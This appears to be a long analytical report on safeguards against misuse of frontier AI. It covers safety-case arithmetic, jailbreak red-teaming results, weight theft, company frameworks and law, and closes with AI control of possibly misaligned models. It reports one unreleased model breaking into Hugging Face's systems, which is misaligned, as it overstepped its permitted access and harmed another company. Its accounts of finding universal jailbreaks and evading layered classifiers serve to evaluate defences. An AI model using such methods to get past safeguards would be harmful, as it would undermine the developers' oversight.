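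The developer should also stop trusting the safeguards on its own service. A thief who has the weights can look for jailbreaks in private, as often as he likes, and then try the successful ones on the public version. Closely related models may have the same weaknesses. The developer therefore has to retest its classifiers, assuming the attacker has studied the model's internals, and may have to replace the model sooner than planned.

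## Estimating how much risk the layers remove together

A developer with these layers in place still has to decide whether they make the model safe enough to release. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose chatbot, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm.

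A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer sets a threshold for the expected harm that the chatbot may add each year, such as a number of deaths, and has to show that the true figure is lower. To do so, it measures how much extra work the safeguards create for an attacker, then estimates how many attackers would give up.

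### Measuring the attacker's extra work

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause the harm. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. The results for each tester are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they have had answered after a given amount of time.

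Account bans complicate the test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has little time left to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore split the test in two. In the main test, when the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds a penalty to their time instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines the size of the penalty.

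Patching needs a similar correction because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, while a real novice has laboratory work to do and can use only a few answers a day. The imaginary developer normally patches every 24 hours. In the test, it also patches as soon as a tester has received answers to as many requests as a novice would make in a day.

The results mean little unless the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, tell them how the system works, and give them a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets. They would also pay a bonus for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, because shareholders profit if the testers fail and the model is released.

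### From extra work to added harm

The second half of the method is an "uplift model", a calculation that compares three situations: no chatbot, an unprotected chatbot, and a chatbot with safeguards. In each, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Only *p*(*t*) differs between the three situations. The added risk is *R* with the protected chatbot minus *R* with no chatbot.

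The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs two months to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, and the red team's curves suggest that jailbreaking the protected model to get the same answers would add four months, the novice would need six months in total.

In an invented example, 100 people a year start an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success.

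| Situation | Time needed | People who keep going that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 12 months | 2 | 0.02 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 2 months | 50 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 6 months | 10 | 0.10 |

The unprotected chatbot adds 0.48 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.08, so the safeguards remove five sixths of the added risk. But the result is very sensitive to people's persistence. If 20 people instead of 10 would keep going for six months, the protected chatbot's added risk rises to 0.18, although the safeguards are just as strong. Clymer and colleagues estimate persistence from a survey of experts, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly.

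The first row is uncertain too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The exercises also tend to stop once the model has produced harmful text, so they don't show whether a novice could use it.

### The assumptions

The uplift model makes six assumptions:

1. Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks.
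2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The chatbot affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Safeguards don't change which requests novices make, or in what order.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. They don't rank them, but the result seems to depend most on the third, because attackers can share what they find. If one person posts a universal jailbreak, nobody else needs the four extra months of work, and the added risk in the example rises from 0.08 back to 0.48. The fourth is also doubtful. A very capable chatbot might tempt people who would never have tried without it, or make a successful attack worse,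 and the risk model leaves out both effects.

A separate simulation covers the shared jailbreak. Attempts start at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually, because most novices still have a lot of work left, and in the published example it takes three months to cross the threshold. The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning, so it would act in time.

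The one-month figure is arbitrary and suits biology much better than hacking. The mass theft of login credentials that ITPro described took under six hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question, and say their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate the extra work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

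Six hours is still an improvement on earlier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The table lists these results with those from the bug bounties and public contests on Anthropic's classifiers.

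| Date of test or report | What the testers attacked | Testers | Time spent | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | AISI | 6 hours | 1 |
| 2026 | Claude with probe and classifier, weapons | Bounty hunters | About 1,700 hours | None |
| December 2025 | Several generations of models | AISI | Minutes, later several hours | At least 1 per model |
| February 2025 | Claude with earlier classifiers, chemical weapons | 339 members of the public | About 3,700 hours | 1, and 1 borderline |
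| 2025 | Claude with prototype classifiers, weapons | 183 bounty hunters | Over 3,000 hours | None |

How well a model resists jailbreaking depends as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, an AISI researcher describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the improved resistance to developers' effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable. A safety case for biology therefore provides very little evidence about a model's safeguards against fraud.

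The gap between six hours and thousands also reflects who was searching. AISI's testers are professionals, and developers give them help that attackers lack. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the model with some guardrails removed, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that it could test the others. Most bounty hunters have less skill and less access, and they spend many of their hours on ideas that someone else has already tried.

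A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than its total hours suggest. If hunters find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,700 hours without one is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of one every 570 hours. Ten people working full time would work 570 hours in about a week and a half.

Developers now also run automated searches for jailbreaks, which they measure in chip-hours. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 200,000 hours for one part of the search on the next model. These figures measure OpenAI's effort and don't show how much work an attacker would need. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which had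 access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and OpenAI says it has added mitigations.

Six hours of expert work is far less than the four months in the invented example. If every novice could do what AISI did, the third row of that table would look almost the same as the second. The argument that safeguards stop novices therefore assumes that novices are much worse at this than AISI, that they can't easily buy or copy a jailbreak, and that the developer bans accounts and patches quickly. Red-team hours are only a starting point because they don't measure these things. This may be why Clymer and colleagues have their imaginary developer buy up jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls within a novice's reach.

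### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives a reliable estimate of their combined strength only if the layers fail independently. Suppose refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, such as a disguise that none of them was trained on. These attacks always succeed, and the rest still succeed 0.1% of the time. The overall success rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high as before. Because almost all of this comes from the shared weakness, cutting each layer's own miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the total only to 5.0%, while making the shared weakness five times rarer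 would reduce it to 1.1%.

Testing the layers one at a time reveals little of the problem. Each would appear to miss 14.5% of attacks, and three independent layers with that miss rate would together let through only 0.3%. The developer has to attack the complete system to find the actual rate. Even the 5% found that way understates the risk, because attackers don't pick their methods at random, and someone who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time.

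Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even when the layers are independent. An attacker who can make 1,000 separate attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Bans and request limits reduce the number of attempts, which is a reason to count them as part of the defense against jailbreaks.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals for biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. Separate training should help against attacks that exploit one model's quirks, but probably less against an attack that is new to everyone. In a test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model. Some of the remaining 17.1% may come from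 disagreement about what to refuse, and SecureBio noted that the previous model's answers varied in how risky they were. Still, two layers that each missed 10% of these requests independently would together miss only 1%.

Testers have defeated layered filters one after another, and in February 2026 AISI announced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Adding theft to the estimate

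Clymer and colleagues argue in their safety case that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. But a thief who takes the weights removes most of the safeguards from the stolen copy, so a complete estimate has to include theft.

Suppose an unprotected model would cause 10 units of harm a year, and safeguards reduce this to 0.5. Suppose also that each year starts with a 10% chance that someone steals the weights, which would bring the harm back to 10. Theft then adds 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95 units on average, nearly twice the harm that the safeguards miss.

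| | Harm that gets past the safeguards | Added by theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Safeguards miss half as much | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| Theft is half as likely | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Halving the chance of theft reduces the total by about 0.48, and halving what the safeguards miss reduces it by about 0.23. The two reductions are equal when the yearly chance of theft equals the share of harm that the safeguards let through, which is 5% here. The better the safeguards are, the smaller the risk of theft has to be before a developer can neglect it. The cost of each improvement also matters, and halving the chance of theft by a state could be far more expensive than retraining a classifier.

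The assumption that a theft restores all 10 units is pessimistic. A government that steals a model to catch up with a rival has good reasons to keep it from terrorists, and some of the novices in the estimate would never get access to the stolen copy. But nobody can undo a theft. If the chance of theft is 10% a year, the chance that somebody has a stolen copy reaches 27% after three years.

### When an open model catches up

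Once anyone can download an open-weight model as good as a closed one, a stolen copy of the closed model matters less. The closed model's safeguards also prevent less harm, because people whose requests it refuses can use the open model instead. If the open model comes out six months after the closed one, the safeguards prevent about 4.75 units of harm in the first year instead of 9.5, and none after that.

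Two organizations published estimates of this lag in 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, its closest match was a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The other estimates are from the *Open-weight models* page of the research group Epoch AI. The table's last column applies each lag to the invented example.

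| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Harm that safeguards prevent in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 4.8 to 5.5 units |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 3.2 to 5.5 units |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | 3.2 units |

The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend. It has narrowed in AISI's hacking tests, which put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but has grown slightly in Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, which was about three months in October 2025. Both estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model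 for hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The average lag between closed and open models can hide the cases that matter most. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI also tested only hacking, and an open model could match a closed one at writing exploits but contain much less information about biological viruses, particularly if its developer filtered the training data.

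A short lag reduces the value of preventing theft even more than it reduces the value of safeguards. In the calculation above, the theft happened at the start of the year, but a thief may need time. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the year and an open model arrives after six months, there is about a 5% chance that the theft comes first, and the thief's head start is then three months on average. Over those six months, theft adds about 0.12 units, compared with 0.25 that gets past the safeguards, so improving the safeguards is the better use of effort. The first calculation is closer to the truth for a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody else will match for years.

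The open model also weakens closed developers' incentive to keep their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define a chatbot's added risk as the difference from a world without it but with everyone else's models. A closed developer with an unprotected rival could therefore drop its safeguards and truthfully report that it had added almost no risk. If several developers do this, each can cite the others' models, and the total harm can be large even though no developer's share is large. A regulator would probably want to see the total harm as well as each developer's contribution.

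### Why nobody can check the final number

If a developer estimates that its model has a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, the estimate is very hard to disprove. Five years without a catastrophe would be 99.5% likely if the true risk were 0.1% per year, and still 95% likely if it were ten times higher. At 95% confidence, five such years rule out only a yearly risk above about 45%. Supporting the 0.1% figure from the track record alone would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, but developers replace their models every few months.

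Estimates of the average damage have a similar problem, because a few extreme cases can make up nearly all of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people each and one kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths, but an analyst who studied 50 attacks would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the extreme ones, in which case they would estimate the average at ten.

A developer can check some of the inputs more easily than others. It can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, how fast it bans a test account, and how many days it takes to notice a leak its own staff planted. It can also ask its experts to predict next quarter's jailbreaks and see how often they are right. These checks can show that an estimate is too optimistic, for example when a universal jailbreak takes six hours and the safety case assumed months. They can't confirm how many people want to cause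 mass deaths or how long those people persist. The final figure is proportional to the number of such people and highly sensitive to how long they persist.

Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than having no model. They handle the uncertainty by choosing cautious values. But the safety margins multiply, so if a developer sets five inputs at three times its best guess, the result is 243 times what its best guesses would give. A company that followed such a figure would hold back harmless models, and its managers would soon learn to disregard it. Clymer and colleagues call this danger "crying wolf" and leave reliable estimates that depend less on caution to future work.

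## What developers and governments require, and where practice stands

Nobody can check an estimate of a model's total risk, so developers tie most of their precautions to what the model can do, which is easier to test. A frontier safety framework is a company policy that names dangerous abilities in advance and states which protections the company will have in place once a model has one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Twenty companies had promised one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

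### From a test result to a required safeguard

A typical framework works in five steps:

1. The company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a known pathogen.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes realistic.
3. It tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training.
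4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards on the service and a certain level of security around the weights.
5. If these protections aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

Many frameworks leave out one of these steps. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve, weight security in eleven, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which is a serious gap because a test that underestimates the model can fail to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

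The table compares the frameworks of three leading developers. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in biology and chemistry | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher one for replacing scarce experts on novel weapons | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
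| Threshold in hacking | None | High: automates attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| What crossing it triggers | Classifiers, access controls, red teaming, bug bounties and security controls | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, and a review of the safety case before release |
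| Attackers the weights must withstand | Opportunistic thieves, but not sophisticated insiders | No fixed class of attacker | Roughly those of RAND's SL2 for biology and hacking |
| Does internal use count? | Mainly for sabotage by the model and automated research | Yes, at Critical | Yes, for models that greatly speed up AI research |

The companies largely agree about biology but disagree about hacking. METR lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's 2025 policy covered, but the current version has no threshold for them. Anthropic still kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, so a company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no written promise to hold it to.

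Google DeepMind and Anthropic give similar reasons for protecting weights less strictly than one might expect. DeepMind thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its main worry was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It therefore did not require protection against sophisticated insiders under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), its standard for models that could help novices make such weapons. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

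This reasoning holds only if the thief keeps the weights private. If the thief publishes them, many people will have a model without safeguards. The reasoning also weakens as the safeguards improve, because theft then makes up a growing share of the remaining risk.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates an ability as High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and as Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. While a model with a High ability remains unreleased, the company needs only suitable security controls. If the ability is Critical, the company also needs safeguards against the model's dangers during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

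The first Critical designation took about four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026 that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily.

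OpenAI had already begun to tighten security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on the tools and networks that a model can reach, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. Part of the pressure to tighten security came from a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

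On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but restrict its most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API would stop.

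The framework worked in one respect, because OpenAI acted while it was still unsure of the result, 25 days before confirming it. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were good enough. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell whether Astra's release met the standard, or what result would have prevented the release.

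According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before they continue certain kinds of training. These procedures are better than the earlier ones, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

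### What Anthropic's rewrite changed

In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic made a firm commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a different arrangement, which it has revised four times since.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most on weight security. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, while promising that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures and will apply to more uses of the model.

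Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors:

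- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
- If every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them.
- If one competitor merely has a better measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

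The first two promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. They wouldn't cover a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't do either of those things. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering how its protections work and how much risk remains. It must disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the report relies heavily on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, it needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and grades its own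 progress.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the old promise was weaker than it looked. Still, a company that has to break a clear promise in public faces consequences, and the rewrite removes many of them.

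### What the law adds

Company frameworks are voluntary, but several laws now refer to them. These laws mostly let a company decide what its framework requires, but oblige it to write the framework down and follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, which the law calls models with systemic risk, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure that holds them. A code of practice supplies the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to demonstrate that they comply with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

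The code covers help with weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so they have to plan for a more dangerous model before they have one. They must also name the attackers they intend to keep from stealing their models, and the list must include insiders and outsiders without state backing. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt from the security rules, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from them.

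California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the company defines its capability thresholds, which protections it applies, how it handles risks from models used only inside the company, and how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also builds on company frameworks, according to GovAI.

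| Instrument | Binding? | Who decides how strong the protection must be? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The law requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and regulators judge it |
| EU code of practice | Only for companies that sign | The company sets tiers and a security goal, which the AI Office can examine |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company, which must then keep its word |
| Company frameworks | No, except where a law makes them so | The company |
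| RAND's security levels | No | RAND |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which is well under 1% of what it costs to develop a leading model. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause, it is hard to see how it could violate that commitment. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

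Companies can also keep their main safety policy separate from the document they write for regulators. Anthropic says it uses separate compliance frameworks to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with chapters on weight security, serious incidents and outside experts. The separation lets a company change its voluntary policy quickly, but readers can't assume that a court would enforce an ambitious promise in that better-known document.

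### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

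| Area | Median score | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Protective measures | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score without developing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where they can borrow methods from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail.

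The most damaging finding is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Without that definition, a company can describe its safeguards in detail but can't show that they are enough. Under the researchers' benchmark, a company should also pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its protections, and explain why meeting that standard keeps the risk acceptable.

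In its current policy, for example, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This is a more useful standard than "robust safeguards" because testers can compare the new system with the old one. But the policy doesn't explain why the old system was good enough, or whether it would still be good enough for a more capable model.

The scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score badly. The researchers also had to use judgment in deciding whether a commitment was present, and they did not score how good it was. Anthropic's score predates a rewrite of its policy that added risk reports but weakened the promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies could all lower their standards together if they measure their risk against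 competitors'.

### How secure the weights are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals but not capable states. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The accounts don't identify the assessors or the missing controls.

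Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, was more definite, saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China (quoted in Free Press Journal, 2026).

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Proto Thema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against advanced state-backed threats and said that protecting the best models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

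According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company said it was investing in stronger protection and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission makes the newspaper's account more credible, at least for Anthropic.

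It also fits the company's own rules. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders as well as other attackers, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, despite the similar names.

OpenAI's security has improved since 2025, when it suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* describes fingerprint scans at office doors, offline computers for important technology, and a rule that blocks unapproved outside connections. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. These measures are serious, but most belong to the lower and middle parts of RAND's scale, and the threat has grown. By the time of the December report, OpenAI had a model that it considered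 capable of breaking into many well-protected systems. A state that stole Astra could use it to attack others.

### Should stronger security be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that a company bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a security measure costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $10 billion. On average, the measure saves the company $100 million a year, so the company would lose money by buying it. But it also saves everyone else $500 million a year, which makes the total benefit three times the cost.

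Competition makes the problem worse, because strict security slows a company's research. If every company had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others by meeting it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic's defense of its rewrite supports the same conclusion. If a company can't reasonably follow the best rules unless others do, someone has to make the others follow them. Anthropic writes that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

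Opponents of a mandate can object that it would be costly and cause delays. Rosen, who wants more government involvement, agrees that moving to a higher security level would slow model development. A national rule also wouldn't bind foreign competitors. If it slowed American companies enough for a less careful foreign developer to take the lead, the most dangerous model might be less well protected than before.

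Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. Anthropic no longer lists controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. In the five months after the February rewrite, it revised the definition of a capability threshold three times. OpenAI was rewriting its framework the same month Astra triggered it. A legislature could hardly have kept up with either company, and an outdated rule can make security staff spend time on the wrong defenses.

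A rule could avoid some of this by specifying which attackers a company must withstand and letting the company choose the measures. An outside auditor would then test whether those measures work. But a flexible rule depends on the judgment of whoever applies it, and Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Auditors who get most of their income from a few AI companies also have a reason to be lenient.

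A standards body could update detailed requirements faster than a legislature. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards will carry more weight if people outside the three companies can set requirements that the companies dislike.

The case for a mandate is strongest at SL3. Auditors could check companies against RAND's list of controls for that level, and the two companies are apparently close to it already, so the cost should be bearable. SL4 and SL5 are harder to require by law, because experts still disagree about which measures work and some of the necessary technology isn't ready. Companies also can't assess foreign intelligence services on their own. Rosen argues that they need classified threat assessments and specialized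 expertise from the government, so a law requiring protection against states would have to provide that help too.

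## How the measures change when the model itself is the threat

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues sort AI risks into four groups by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user has bad intent in misuse, and the model has it in misalignment. Nobody has it in the other two groups, mistakes and structural risks. A model may harm people by mistake, for example by overloading a power line it doesn't know needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact.

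They chose this scheme because the remedies depend on who has bad intent. Ordinary testing prevents most mistakes, but an adversary looks for whatever the tests missed. A misaligned model knowingly acts against its developer's intent. This includes plotting in secret, but also acting on a bias that training has made automatic and causing harm without trying to hide it.

### Two lines of defense

Google DeepMind aims to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors from accessing dangerous abilities. This doesn't work for misalignment, because the model already has access to its own abilities. DeepMind's first line of defense is therefore to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals.

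To train a model to behave well, people have to recognize good and bad behavior, which is difficult once the model knows more than they do. In amplified oversight, AI systems help the human judge. For example, two copies of a model might point out the flaws in each other's answers, which helps the judge notice errors they would otherwise miss. The developer trains the model on these judgments, then looks for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and adds them to the training.

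The second line of defense, AI control, limits the harm if the training has failed. It treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who may secretly work for someone else. The model gets only the permissions it needs for its task and works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can affect. The developer logs the model's actions, and monitoring can work in two stages, like the screening of users' requests.

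Shah and colleagues expect developers to restrict AI systems more precisely than they restrict employees, because an AI system usually has a narrower task. For example, an agent that repairs one program doesn't need access to the company's email.

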